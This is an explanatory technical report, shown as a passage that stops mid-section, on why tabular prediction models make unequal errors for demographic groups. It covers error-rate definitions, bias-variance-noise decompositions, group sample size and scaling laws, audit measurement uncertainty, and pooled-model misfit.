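# Why prediction models make more errors for some groups: group size, group differences, base rates and noise

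## Unequal error rates and the parts they divide into

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, face another arrest, die in intensive care or leave a job. Most of these models work on tabular data, which has one row per person and one column per recorded fact, such as age, occupation, earlier arrests or a laboratory value. The facts the model uses are called its features. Another column holds the outcome, which is known only for past cases. A learning method fits a rule to these past cases (the training examples), and the rule turns a new person's features into a score, usually an estimated probability of the outcome. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a yes-or-no prediction.

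Prediction models often have a higher error rate for one demographic group than for another. An error gap is the difference between two groups in one of a model's error rates. A model has several error rates, and a group can fare worse on one but better on another, so an error gap is hard to interpret without knowing which rate it refers to.

### Several error rates from one table

Suppose a model scores 1,000 people from group A and 500 from group B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only three different scores and predicts "yes" for any score above 0.5.

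| Score | Prediction | A, with outcome | A, without | B, with outcome | B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | 320 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.4 | no | 160 | 240 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | no | 20 | 180 | 40 | 360 |
| Total | | 500 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

All the usual measures come out of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group for whom the outcome occurs | 500/1,000 = 50% | 100/500 = 20% |
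| Overall error | share of the group with a wrong prediction | 260/1,000 = 26% | 70/500 = 14% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | among people without the outcome, the share predicted to have it | 80/500 = 16% | 10/400 = 2.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | among people with the outcome, the share predicted not to have it | 180/500 = 36% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | among people predicted to have the outcome, the share who have it | 320/400 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
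| AUC | chance that a random person with the outcome gets a higher score than a random person without it (ties count half) | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Group B has the lower overall error but the higher false negative rate (FNR). Its overall error is lower because four in five people in group B do not have the outcome, and the model correctly predicts "no" for nearly all of them. But it misses 60 of the 100 who do have the outcome. Whether that hurts group B depends on how the predictions are used. False negatives are the more harmful errors if a "yes" leads to treatment. If it leads to detention, false positives are more harmful, and group B fares better.

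The same pattern appears in real data. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained an income model without sex as a feature. The model's overall error was lower for women than for men, but its false negative rate was higher for women (0.448, against 0.388 for men, with overlapping confidence intervals).

A score is calibrated within groups when, in each group, people given a score of r have the outcome at rate r. The made-up model meets this condition exactly. Of the people with a score of 0.4, 160 out of 400 in group A have the outcome, and 20 out of 50 in group B. So a model can have perfect calibration and identical PPVs while its FNRs differ by 24 percentage points. When base rates are unequal, some conflict of this kind is unavoidable for any imperfect score. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan,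 also warns against reading a calibrated score as an individual's own probability. The people with a score of 0.4 may include some whose probability is 0.1 and others whose probability is 0.7.

### Why leaving out the group does not equalise errors

A model can have unequal error rates even if it is group-blind, meaning that it does not get the group attribute as an input. The made-up model could well be group-blind. At every score the two groups have the outcome at the same rate, so the attribute would add nothing to the prediction. The errors differ because the groups differ in their features, and hence in their scores. The predictions are least reliable at a score of 0.4, where 40% of them are wrong, and 40% of group A has that score but only 10% of group B. The groups also differ in how often the outcome occurs, so each error rate is calculated over a different share of each group. The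 FNR, for example, covers only people who have the outcome, who make up half of group A and a fifth of group B.

The relationship between features and outcome can also differ between groups. Suppose that among people with a certain set of features, the probability of the outcome is 0.7 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and that two thirds of these people belong to group A. A model that doesn't use group membership estimates a probability of 0.6 for all of them. It predicts "yes" for everyone and is wrong for 30% of those in group A and 60% of those in group B. If it used group membership, it could predict "no" for those in group B and be wrong for only 40% of them. In this case, leaving out group membership widens the gap in error rates from 10 to 30 percentage points.

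Removing a sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity from the training data sometimes has almost no effect, because other features can substitute for it. One feature slightly correlated with the attribute doesn't predict it well, but *Classification* points out that many such features together can predict it accurately. A model that would have used the attribute then learns essentially the same function from those features. The effect depends on the dataset, because a short, hand-picked list of features may contain no good substitute.

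Including the group attribute as an input doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. The online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* fits a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features, to synthetic hiring records with gender among the inputs. The false negative rate is 19% for men, 26% for women and 36% for non-binary applicants.

### The best possible prediction and two ways to miss it

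Some errors would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect learning method. People with the same features can have different outcomes, and a model that receives only those features must treat them alike. If the outcome has probability p among people with features x, a model makes the fewest mistakes by predicting "yes" when p exceeds one half and "no" otherwise. The cut-off moves when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The prediction with the lowest expected error that the available features allow is called optimal, or Bayes-optimal. The error that remains under it is the irreducible error, known as noise in the literature on decompositions. Where p is 0.8, the irreducible error is 0.2.

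A group's irreducible error therefore depends on its risk distribution, which is the spread of its members' true probabilities given the features. The error is larger when more of those probabilities are close to one half rather than to 0 or 1. If the three scores in the table are the true probabilities for the only three kinds of people the features can distinguish, then the made-up model is already optimal, and the overall errors of 26% and 14% are wholly irreducible, as is the gap between them. However, error is irreducible only relative to the features in the data. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unrecorded variables, and recording some of them can reduce it.

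Real models fall short of the optimum. We can see how by imagining that we draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and fit a model to each.

Misfit is the distance between the learning method's average prediction across those training sets and the optimal prediction. A straight-line rule for a curved relationship makes errors in the same places whichever examples it is trained on. Statisticians call this bias, but this report uses "misfit" because "bias" could be confused with prejudice here.

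Sampling variance is the part of a model's error that comes from which training examples happened to be sampled. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, showed this by fitting 100 logistic regressions to different resamples of COMPAS, a widely used dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. All 100 models agreed about one person but were evenly split about another. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, roughly half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that two retrained models would agree about them less than 70% of the time.

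### Splitting the gap

The definitions above come from *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, in which Domingos used them to split a learning method's expected error at a single point. Chen and colleagues averaged the result over each group and took the difference between the groups. In their notation, A is the group (0 or 1), X the features, Y the outcome (0 or 1) and D a random training set of fixed size. L(u, v) is the loss from predicting one value when the other is right. Zero-one loss is 1 if u and v differ and 0 if they match; squared loss is (u − v)².

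For people in group a with features x, three predictions matter. The optimal prediction is y\*. The prediction of the model trained on D is ŷ. The main prediction, ỹ, summarises all the retrained models: it is their majority vote under zero-one loss and their mean under squared loss. Noise, misfit and variance at that point are then

N(x, a) = average of L(y\*, Y) over outcomes Y

B(x, a) = L(y\*, ỹ)

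V(x, a) = average of L(ỹ, ŷ) over training sets D

Theorem 1 of the paper states that group a's expected error rate, γₐ, and the expected error gap, Γ, divide as follows:

γₐ = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here Bₐ is the average of B(x, a) over the people in group a, and Nₐ and Vₐ are the averages of cₙN(x, a) and cᵥV(x, a), where cₙ and cᵥ are weights. Under squared loss, both weights equal 1. Under zero-one loss, cₙ is twice the share of retrained models that agree with the optimal prediction, minus 1, and cᵥ is +1 where the main prediction is optimal and −1 where it is not. The theorem covers overall error, FPR, FNR and mean squared error. For the FNR, the averages include only people in the group who have the outcome, and the noise at a point becomes L(y\*, 1). For the FPR, they include only people in the group without the outcome, and the noise becomes L(y\*,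 0).

Chen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model for unequal misfit, more training examples for unequal variance, and new features for unequal noise. To judge how many more examples are needed, they extrapolate learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples. The advice is sensible as long as the three parts are separate, but under zero-one loss the weights keep them from being separate.

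Take one point where the outcome has probability 0.8, so that the optimal prediction is "yes" and N = 0.2. If 30% of the retrained models predict "no", the expected error is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If 70% predict "no", it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The theorem reproduces both figures, along with the two cases in which every model agrees:

| Share of models predicting "no" | Weighted noise | Misfit | Weighted variance | Expected error |
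|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 70% | −0.08 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.62 |
| 100% | −0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

When every model predicts "no", there is no variance and the error is 0.80. If 30% of them predict "yes" instead, the error drops to 0.62. Variance reduces the error here because the majority prediction is wrong, so the models that deviate from it make the optimal prediction. Domingos thought this helps explain why unstable methods such as decision trees do well in practice.

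The noise column runs from 0.20 to −0.20, although the outcome is equally random in all four rows. The values differ because the weight cₙ depends on how often the models agree with the optimal prediction. When they mostly disagree with it, the weight is negative, because an unlikely outcome makes a non-optimal prediction correct. The "noise" term in a group's error rate therefore depends partly on the model.

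Misfit at a single point can only be 0 or 1. If the share of models predicting "no" goes from 49% to 51%, the expected error barely moves, from 0.494 to 0.506, but misfit jumps from 0 to 1 and the weighted variance goes from 0.49 to −0.49. Cooper and colleagues object to using the majority vote as a reference point because a small change can flip it where retrained models disagree most. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) concludes that, under zero-one loss, misfit and variance averaged separately over a dataset need not add up to the error.

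None of this happens with squared loss. Suppose the same models output scores, with 70% of them giving 0.9 and 30% giving 0.4, so that applying a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the 30% case. The mean score is 0.75. Noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, misfit is (0.8 − 0.75)² = 0.0025 and variance is 0.0525. They add up to the expected squared error, 0.215, without weights, and the noise would be 0.16 for any other model too. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) also restricts the plain additive form to squared loss. *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021) reviews an argument by James that a decomposition for losses like zero-one loss cannot both be additive and keep the usual meanings of its terms. If James is right, better definitions would not solve the problem for zero-one loss.

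Because noise is hard to estimate, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the error gaps of two models on the same data, arguing that the noise terms cancel. This is true for squared loss, but with zero-one loss the terms cancel at best approximately, because the paper's noise weight cₙ changes from one model to the next.

### When irreducible error differs

According to the paper's Proposition 1, if noise differs between the groups (N₀ ≠ N₁), no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more misfit or variance than the optimal prediction. This follows because the gap is zero only when differences in misfit and variance exactly offset the difference in noise, and the optimal prediction has no misfit or variance.

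In the made-up table, lowering the threshold to 0.3 for group B alone would narrow the FNR gap. Group B's FNR would fall from 60% to 40%, close to group A's 36%, but its FPR would rise from 2.5% to 10% and its overall error from 14% to 16%. In the theorem's terms, choosing this threshold means deliberately adding misfit to group B. That may be justified where a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, but then the standard of optimality should not have counted both mistakes equally.

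Chen and colleagues regard such trades as justified only when the model is already close to optimal and nobody can measure further useful features. The proposition does not establish how often that is so or how much of any real gap is irreducible. The differences can be positive or negative, so greater noise in one group can cancel greater misfit in the other, and a gap of zero does not prove that each part is equal across groups.

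### Base rates and wrong labels

Base rates have no term of their own in the theorem, but they affect the class-conditional errors, FPR and FNR, by changing which people those errors average over. Among people with the outcome, 64% of those in group A have a score of 0.8, against 40% in group B. If the made-up model is optimal, misfit and variance are zero, so under the theorem the whole FNR gap of 24 points is noise, with more of it in group B. For overall error, the same model and people give a noise gap of 12 points, with more noise in group A. A claim that group B is noisier, like a claim that it has more errors, therefore needs to specify the type of error.

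*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a different breakdown, for scores that are calibrated over the population as a whole. It takes a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the differences in average score between people of different groups who have the same outcome. This sum equals the score's mean squared error times a second factor. That factor is one group's share among people with the outcome minus its share among people without it, and it is zero when base rates are equal. For group B in the table, the product is 0.156 × (1/6 − 4/9), or about −0.043. Calibration within groups is perfect there, so the whole amount appears as lower average scores for group B, both among people with the outcome (0.44 against 0.64) and among people without it (0.14 against 0.36). The identity has a separate factor for the difference in outcomes,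 which the 2018 theorem includes in its averages.

The decomposition does not account for wrong labels. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in the recorded outcomes from their scope, and Y in their formulas is the outcome as recorded. Suppose the true probability of the outcome is 0.6 for people in one group who share the same features, but a third of their cases go unrecorded. The recorded probability is then 0.4, and the "optimal" prediction changes from "yes" to "no". A model that learns this perfectly has no misfit and no variance, and none of the three terms indicates a problem, even though the prediction is wrong for most of these people.

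The three terms are harder to estimate than to define. Retraining the model on resampled data gives an estimate of the variance. Noise and misfit are both defined relative to the optimal prediction, which, as Cooper and colleagues note, is typically unavailable in practice. Auditing a single trained model does not solve this problem. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents an auditing tool that reports "bias" and "variance" for subgroups, but these are the mean and spread of one model's residuals (prediction minus outcome), and the spread includes irreducible error.

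Researchers disagree about which part is usually large. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) argue that noise and misfit dominate for the simple models common on tabular data, and that variance dominates for large image classifiers. They take the claim about tabular data from earlier literature rather than measuring it, and the COMPAS results of Cooper and colleagues appear to count against it. But variance widens a gap only if it differs between groups, and on COMPAS the retrained models were about equally inconsistent for both racial groups. On Adult, a census table for predicting income, they were less consistent for men than for women.

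### Five explanations

The literature contains five competing explanations for error gaps. They can all be true at the same time, since a small group may also have less complete records and a lower base rate.

- The training data contain too few examples of the smaller group, so that sampling variance weighs more heavily on its predictions.
- The features relate to the outcome differently in the two groups, and a pooled model, trained on all groups together, fits the larger group's pattern at the expense of the smaller one's.
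- The groups have different base rates, which pushes their FPRs and FNRs apart even under optimal prediction.
- The features carry less information about the outcome in one group, which leaves that group with more irreducible error.
- The recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group, so that both the training and the measured error rates rest on a faulty record.

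## The smaller group supplies too few examples

Learning methods usually make fewer errors when they have more examples, and a minority by definition supplies fewer examples than the majority. In *How big data is unfair* (2014), an essay for general readers, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concluded that models will therefore tend to be less accurate for minorities, even when the training data are perfectly unbiased. He also doubted that better methods would remove the disparity, because a method that learns more from less data would improve predictions for the majority too.

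*How big data is unfair* points out that this argument holds only if what a model learns from the majority doesn't carry over faithfully to the minority. If the two groups form one homogeneous population, an example from either group can improve predictions for both. So a shortage of examples hurts a group only to the extent that the model needs to learn something specific to that group.

### What the model learns from everyone and what it learns from one group

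Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work through a case in which we can separate the two kinds of learning exactly. The outcome is a number, such as income, and for a person in group a with features x it is

y = β·x + cₐ + ε

The slopes β measure how much each of the d features adds to the outcome, and they are the same in both groups. The intercept cₐ is a starting level that differs between the groups. The last term, ε, is random with variance σ². A linear model that uses the features and the group estimates the slopes and intercepts by least squares from n examples, nₐ of them from group a. Its expected squared error for a new member of group a has three parts.

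1. The new person's own ε adds σ². No model can predict it, so this part is irreducible.
2. The estimated intercept is slightly off. If the slopes were known, the model would subtract β·x from each outcome in group a and average what remains. An average of nₐ values with variance σ² has variance σ²/nₐ. The other group has a different intercept, so its members are no help here.
3. The estimated slopes are slightly off too, but all n examples help to estimate them. Each slope adds about σ²/n, and together they add about σ²d/n.

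The errors in the slopes and the intercept could in principle reinforce each other, but they cancel on average if the features have a mean of zero in both groups, as Rolf and colleagues assume. For n much larger than d, the total is

error in group a ≈ σ²(1 + 1/nₐ + d/n)

With 20 features and 1,000 examples, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, the mean squared error is about 1.021σ² for group A and 1.030σ² for group B. The gap is 0.009σ², less than 1% of the irreducible error. It is small despite the nine-to-one imbalance because the model has to learn only one number about group B. If the 20 slopes also differed between the groups, the model would have to learn 21 numbers from group B's 100 examples, and the gap would be about 21 times as large, or 0.19σ².

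The calculation also assumes that the model is given each person's group. A model without the group or good substitutes for it among its features can't fit two intercepts. It fits one compromise intercept close to group A's, and more data in the same proportions won't improve it. This problem is misfit, which the next explanation covers. However, in some experiments by Rolf and colleagues, errors for rarely sampled groups rose more steeply when the model received the group attribute, probably because it had too few examples to learn the group-specific parts.

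### A scaling model for group errors

Most models are not linear, and their errors rarely fall in proportion to 1/n. Rolf and colleagues therefore propose a more general approximation, which applies once each group has some minimum number of examples:

error in group a ≈ σₐ² nₐ^(−p) + τₐ² n^(−q) + δₐ

| Term | What it stands for | Its value in the linear case |
|---|---|---|
| σₐ² nₐ^(−p) | error that only examples from group a reduce | σ²/nₐ |
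| τₐ² n^(−q) | error that examples from any group reduce | σ²d/n |
| δₐ | error that remains with unlimited data | σ² |

The constant σₐ² now measures how much group-specific learning the task involves, and the exponent p sets how quickly error falls as examples are added. The floor δₐ contains the irreducible error and any misfit that more data cannot remove. The learning curves of Chen and colleagues have a similar form but lack the middle term, so they cannot represent one group's data reducing another group's error.

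Suppose both groups have σₐ² = τₐ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and a floor of 15%, and that 90% of the examples come from group A.

| All examples | Examples from B | Error in A | Error in B | Gap in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.5% | 28.2% | 6.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 17.1% | 19.2% | 2.1 points |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 15.6% | 16.3% | 0.7 points |

Group B supplies 10% of the examples in every row, yet the gap falls by a factor of ten. The gap depends on how many examples the group has, so a minority share of a very large dataset may be enough. This limits Hardt's argument, which relies on minorities having proportionately less data. The middle term is the same for both groups here, so it cancels out of the gap. The examples that everyone shares therefore improve predictions for both groups without narrowing the gap between them.

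The gap goes to zero in the table only because both groups have the same floor. If group B's floor were two points higher, the gap would settle at two points however much data anyone collected.

If the groups' shares stay fixed, halving the gap takes 2^(1/p) times as much data, where p is the exponent. That is four times as much for p = 0.5, 32 times for p = 0.2 and about a thousand times for p = 0.1. Rolf and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.02 and 0.21 on two tabular datasets, but they caution that a range of constants can fit the same results. If the true exponents are near that low, a shortage of examples could cause the gap even where collecting enough of them to close it is impractical.

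### The mix of examples that minimises overall error

Under the scaling model, the majority's larger share of the population does not justify a small minority sample, even if the only goal is to reduce the average error over the whole population.

Let sₐ be group a's share of the population and tₐ its share of a training set of fixed size. The only part of the average error that depends on the mix is the sum of sₐσₐ²tₐ^(−p) over the groups. At the best mix, swapping an example from one group for an example from another must bring no gain, so sₐσₐ²tₐ^(−(p+1)) has to be equal for all groups. It follows that

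tₐ is proportional to (sₐσₐ²)^(1/(p+1))

The exponent 1/(p+1) is below 1, so it brings unequal shares closer together. With equal constants and p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 19% of the training examples. The table shows the effect for the 1,000 examples above.

| B's share of the training data | Error in A | Error in B | Gap in overall error | Average error in the population |
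|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5% | 28.2% | 6.7 points | 22.16% |
| 19% | 21.7% | 25.4% | 3.7 points | 22.05% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0 | 22.63% |

Raising group B's share of the training examples from 10% to 19% removes almost half of the gap and slightly lowers the average error. This helps because group B's learning curve is still steep at 100 examples, while group A's has nearly flattened at 900. Using equal numbers from both groups closes the gap but raises the average error by about half a point.

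Rolf and colleagues prove that when there are more than two groups and the constants are equal, every group with less than an equal share of the population should get at least its population share of the data. The result can fail if the constants differ. For example, if σₐ² for group B were a quarter of group A's, the best share of the data for group B would be 8%, less than its share of the population. The proof also assumes that p is the same for all groups, but p often differs between groups in the paper's own fits.

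Giving extra weight to the scarce examples is less effective than collecting more. If each group's weight is its population share divided by its training share, the training objective is an unbiased estimate of the average error across the population. But counting each of a hundred people nine times adds no information about the rest of their group, and when a group is badly under-represented, the large weights magnify chance peculiarities in a few people's records.

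### When group size hardly matters

If features and outcome are related in the same way in both groups and the model captures that relation, the group-specific constant σₐ² is zero, and every mix of training examples does equally well. In the linear case, both groups have the same intercept and the model fits only one. The error is then about σ²(1 + (d+1)/n) for both groups, whether group B supplies 500 of the examples or 10.

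Group A's records can improve predictions for group B only if the model captures the relation between features and outcome. If that relation is linear, young people's records can improve a linear model's predictions for old people. They mostly don't help a decision tree do so, because its prediction for each region of the feature space is based on the people in that region. If most of group B is over 60 and hardly anyone in group A is, a tree will have few useful examples for group B even though the relation is the same for everyone. Flexible models therefore need enough examples of people with similar features, whichever group those people belong to.

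The scaling model also assumes that adding examples from other groups never makes predictions for a group worse. Rolf and colleagues report an exception in skin images, where leaving one source study out of the training data raised the AUC on images from the other studies.

### Small groups make the gap hard to measure

A group with few training examples usually has few test examples as well, so the measured gap is also uncertain. Error rates that cover only part of a group are the most uncertain. If the test data contain 500 members of group B and the base rate is 10%, only 50 people count towards the FNR. If the true FNR is 30%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/50) = 0.065, and the 95% interval is about ±13 points. The measured FNR could easily be 20% or 40%.

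A large comparison group barely improves the estimate of the gap between the two groups' FNRs. With 450 people who have the outcome, group A's FNR is accurate to about ±4 points, but the interval for the gap is still ±13 points. If the true FNRs were identical, we would still measure a gap of 10 points or more by chance about one time in seven. To measure group B's FNR to within 3 points, we would need about 900 members who have the outcome, or 9,000 members in all at a base rate of 10%.

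Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn this kind of calculation into a measure of the gap itself. They ask how many test cases a standard significance test needs to detect the difference between error rates ε₁ and ε₂:

N = ½ × ((z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂))²

The constants z_α and z_β depend on how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it may miss a real difference. N is smaller when the gap is larger by the formula's measure. At the usual settings (5% false alarms, 20% misses), detecting the difference between FNRs of 30% and 40% takes about 355 people with the outcome in each group. Detecting the difference between FNRs of 5% and 15% takes about 130. Both gaps are 10 percentage points, but the second one triples the error rate, and random variation hides it less.

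Ranking systems by the number of cases needed to detect a gap can reverse their ranking by the size of the gap. Among five face recognition systems that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compare, one had a gap of 14.8 percentage points between Asian women and Asian men in the rate of correct matches, and another had a gap of 12.9. Detecting the wider gap took 154 cases, while detecting the narrower one took only 101. But the method treats the measured error rates as exact, so it can't be used to determine whether a gap measured on 50 people is real.

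The problem gets worse when an audit compares many groups and reports the largest gap. If ten groups all have a true FNR of 0.3, and each includes 50 people who have the outcome, some estimates will be too high by chance and others too low. The largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, and on average it will be about 20 points, although the true gap is zero. Even with only two groups, the average absolute gap would be about 7 points. Chance errors can't cancel out in these averages because an absolute difference is never negative.

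*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including several used in open-source auditing tools. In simulations that divide about 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six measures overstate the true variation, and the overstatement grows as the groups become smaller and more numerous. A model could therefore appear more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true variation is the same.

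For one of the summaries, the variance across groups, the size of the overstatement has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the second term is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The measured group accuracies will then have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, even though the true accuracies are identical. Since auditors can estimate the standard errors, they can subtract this term.

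Confidence intervals need a further correction. They are usually calculated by resampling the test data many times and recomputing the measure, but resampling adds more random variation to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues subtract both sources of variation. In 1,000 simulations where true performance was equal across groups, ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, and neither did intervals with only the first correction. With both corrections, more than 99% did. When true performance differed, 10% to 15% of uncorrected intervals contained the true variance, compared with 93% to 95% of intervals with both corrections.

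The correction changes a familiar result. Lum and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model on the Adult data, with 87.3% accuracy, and measured how much the share of high earners it correctly identifies (one minus the FNR) varies by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both attributes, which suggests a real disparity, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. American Indian and Eskimo people make up 0.9% of the test data, or roughly 130 people. The oldest age group makes up 0.1%, or about 15 people, and only a minority of the people in these groups are high earners.

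A confidence interval that includes zero can also include a large gap, so it doesn't show that the groups have equal error rates. A model could perform badly for a very small group without a test set of this size revealing it. Auditors sometimes drop the smallest groups to avoid unstable figures, which leaves the people with the least data out of the audit.

### Retrained models disagree about the same people

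Sampling variance also shows in the predictions for individual people. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled data for each of ten divisions into training and test data. If B₀ of the B models predict "no" for a person and B₁ predict "yes", the person's self-consistency (the chance that two of the models agree) is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency runs from about 0.5, when the models are evenly split, to 1, when they all agree. For random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of the test cases had a self-consistency close to 0.5. When only one model is deployed, the people in those cases get a prediction that is close to a coin toss.

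The same instability affects error gaps. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models for the same task can have radically different error rates for a given group, so a study that trains only a few models may report a gap that another few would not show. They reduced the variance by taking the majority vote of the 101 models and predicting only for people with a self-consistency of at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the models to agree. In a second version, they replaced each of the 101 models with the majority vote of dozens of models trained on resampled data. These majority votes vary less than the predictions of single models, so fewer people go without a prediction.

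According to the paper, after this treatment error rates are equal or nearly equal across groups on almost all of the standard benchmarks, without any method designed to make them equal. If this holds, much of the unfairness reported on these datasets came from which examples the models happened to be trained on.

The conclusion about FPR and FNR, however, depends on how the paper's tables count errors. For non-white people in COMPAS, the tables list a false positive rate of 14.7% and a false negative rate of 18.3% for logistic regression. These figures add up to the overall error of 33.0%, so they must be shares of the whole group, not the usual FPR and FNR. We can calculate the usual rates from the same tables, because the base rate equals the share predicted "yes", minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. For single models, this gives an FPR of about 29% for non-white people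 and 21% for white people, and an FNR of 37% and 53%, respectively.

| Logistic regression on COMPAS | People without a prediction | Gap in overall error | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models, on average | none | 0.2 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| Vote of 101 models | 22–23% | 1.1 points | 9 points | 21 points |
| Vote of 101 ensembles | about 4% | 0.9 points | 7 points | 18 points |

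The paper reports that the groups have almost the same overall error from the start. But the gaps in FPR and FNR are large, and they remain after averaging 101 models to reduce the variance, so sampling variance is unlikely to be their main cause.

Adult, one of two datasets that Cooper and colleagues count as exceptions to their finding, doesn't support the group-size explanation any better. With random forests, the gap in overall error between men and women is 12.2 points for single models and 6.5 points after the vote. But the vote leaves 28% of men and 11% of women without a prediction, and single models are wrong about nearly 40% of the people left out. When the voters are more stable, the vote excludes only 5% of men and 2% of women, and the gap is still 10.7 points. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from excluding hard cases. Men also have the higher overall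 error and the less consistent predictions, whereas a shortage of examples would affect women more, since the training data contain about twice as many men.

Averaging doesn't necessarily help the worse-off group most, either. On New York mortgage applications, when the averaged models were more stable, wrongly predicted rejections fell from 10.1% to 8.0% of all Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% of all other applicants, so the gap widened. Cooper and colleagues rarely found that one group's predictions were systematically less stable than another's.

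Predictions can change even when the training examples stay the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to predict income from census records. They trained it 50 times in each of three conditions, varying the network's random starting weights, the order in which it saw the examples, or both. They measured the gap between women and men by averaging the differences in FPR and in the share of positives found. This gap varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied much less. Changing only the order produced as much variation as changing both, and changing only the starting weights produced little. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the variation in the gap to less certain predictions for under-represented groups. An audit of one trained network would miss this effect of scarcity,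 which is not strictly sampling variance because the sample never changes.

### The pattern of errors to expect

If a gap in error rates between groups comes mainly from a shortage of examples, it should shrink along a power law as the dataset grows and each group's share stays fixed. If only the smaller group grows, the gap should close when the groups are about equal in size, provided the power-law constants are the same for both.

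Predictions should also vary more between retrained models for members of the smaller group than for members of the larger group with similar probabilities of the outcome. The probabilities must be similar because predictions are unstable for anyone near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, two models that estimate 0.49 and 0.51 give the same person opposite predictions, even though both estimates are within about one percentage point of the true probability.

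A shortage of examples should not favour false positives over false negatives, or the reverse. Suppose that half of group B has a true probability of 0.4 of a positive outcome and the other half 0.6, and that the model estimates each probability from 25 examples. The standard error is then about 0.1, so about 15% of models retrained on new samples would put the first half above the 0.5 threshold, adding false positives, and about 15% would put the second half below it, adding false negatives. Under optimal prediction both the FPR and the FNR would be 40%, and the shortage of data raises both to about 43%.

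This balance fails when nearly everyone in a group is on the same side of the threshold. With rare outcomes, that is often the "no" side, so random variation mainly changes "no" predictions to "yes", which raises the FPR and slightly lowers the FNR. This effect comes from a few unstable predictions, and averaging over retrained models would remove it. It doesn't explain the gaps in COMPAS, where non-white people have the higher FPR and white people have the higher FNR, because both gaps persist when 101 models vote.

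## One model is fitted to groups that differ

If the same features predict different outcomes in two groups, a single model fitted to both has to compromise between them. In a simple case, we can calculate how much error this compromise adds for each group.

### The pooled slope

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the data and group B supplies 10%. There is one feature, x, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in both groups. The outcome is a number that rises by 1 for each unit of x in group A and by 2 in group B, plus random variation with variance σ². A linear model without the group attribute predicts b·x for everyone. In a group with a true slope of β, its expected squared error is

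σ² + (β − b)²

The first term is irreducible. Least squares picks the b that minimises the average of the second term over the training data, which is 0.9(1 − b)² + 0.1(2 − b)². The minimum is at

b = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

The excess squared error is therefore (1 − 1.1)² = 0.01 in group A and (2 − 1.1)² = 0.81 in group B. More data in the same proportions would only make the estimate of the 1.1 slope more precise. Chen and colleagues would count this excess as misfit, because their optimal prediction uses both the group and the features.

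If the minority's share of the data is s and the slopes differ by Δ, the excess error is (1 − s)²Δ² in the minority and s²Δ² in the majority, so the gap is (1 − 2s)Δ². When the groups are equal in size, the gap is zero, but the model fits neither group. Its slope is 1.5, and both groups have an excess error of 0.25. Each group influences the slope in proportion to its share of the data times its variance of x, so if the variance of x were nine times as large in group B, that group would have as much influence as group A.

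When a model makes yes-or-no predictions, a group that is only slightly larger can determine all of them. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, construct a case with 604 people in group A and 600 in group B. Two yes-or-no features divide them into four types. Within each type, about two thirds of one group have the outcome and about two thirds of the other group do not. Group A has one more person of each type, so the most accurate pooled model makes the best prediction for group A for each type. It is wrong for 33% of group A and 67% of group B. Separate models would be wrong for 33% of each group, while a pooled model forced to be equally accurate for both would be wrong for 50% of each.

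### A missing attribute or a rigid model

The linear model in the first example lacks the group attribute, but adding it alone would not help, because that would only shift all predictions for one group up or down by the same amount. Group B needs a steeper slope, which also requires the product of the group attribute and x as an input.

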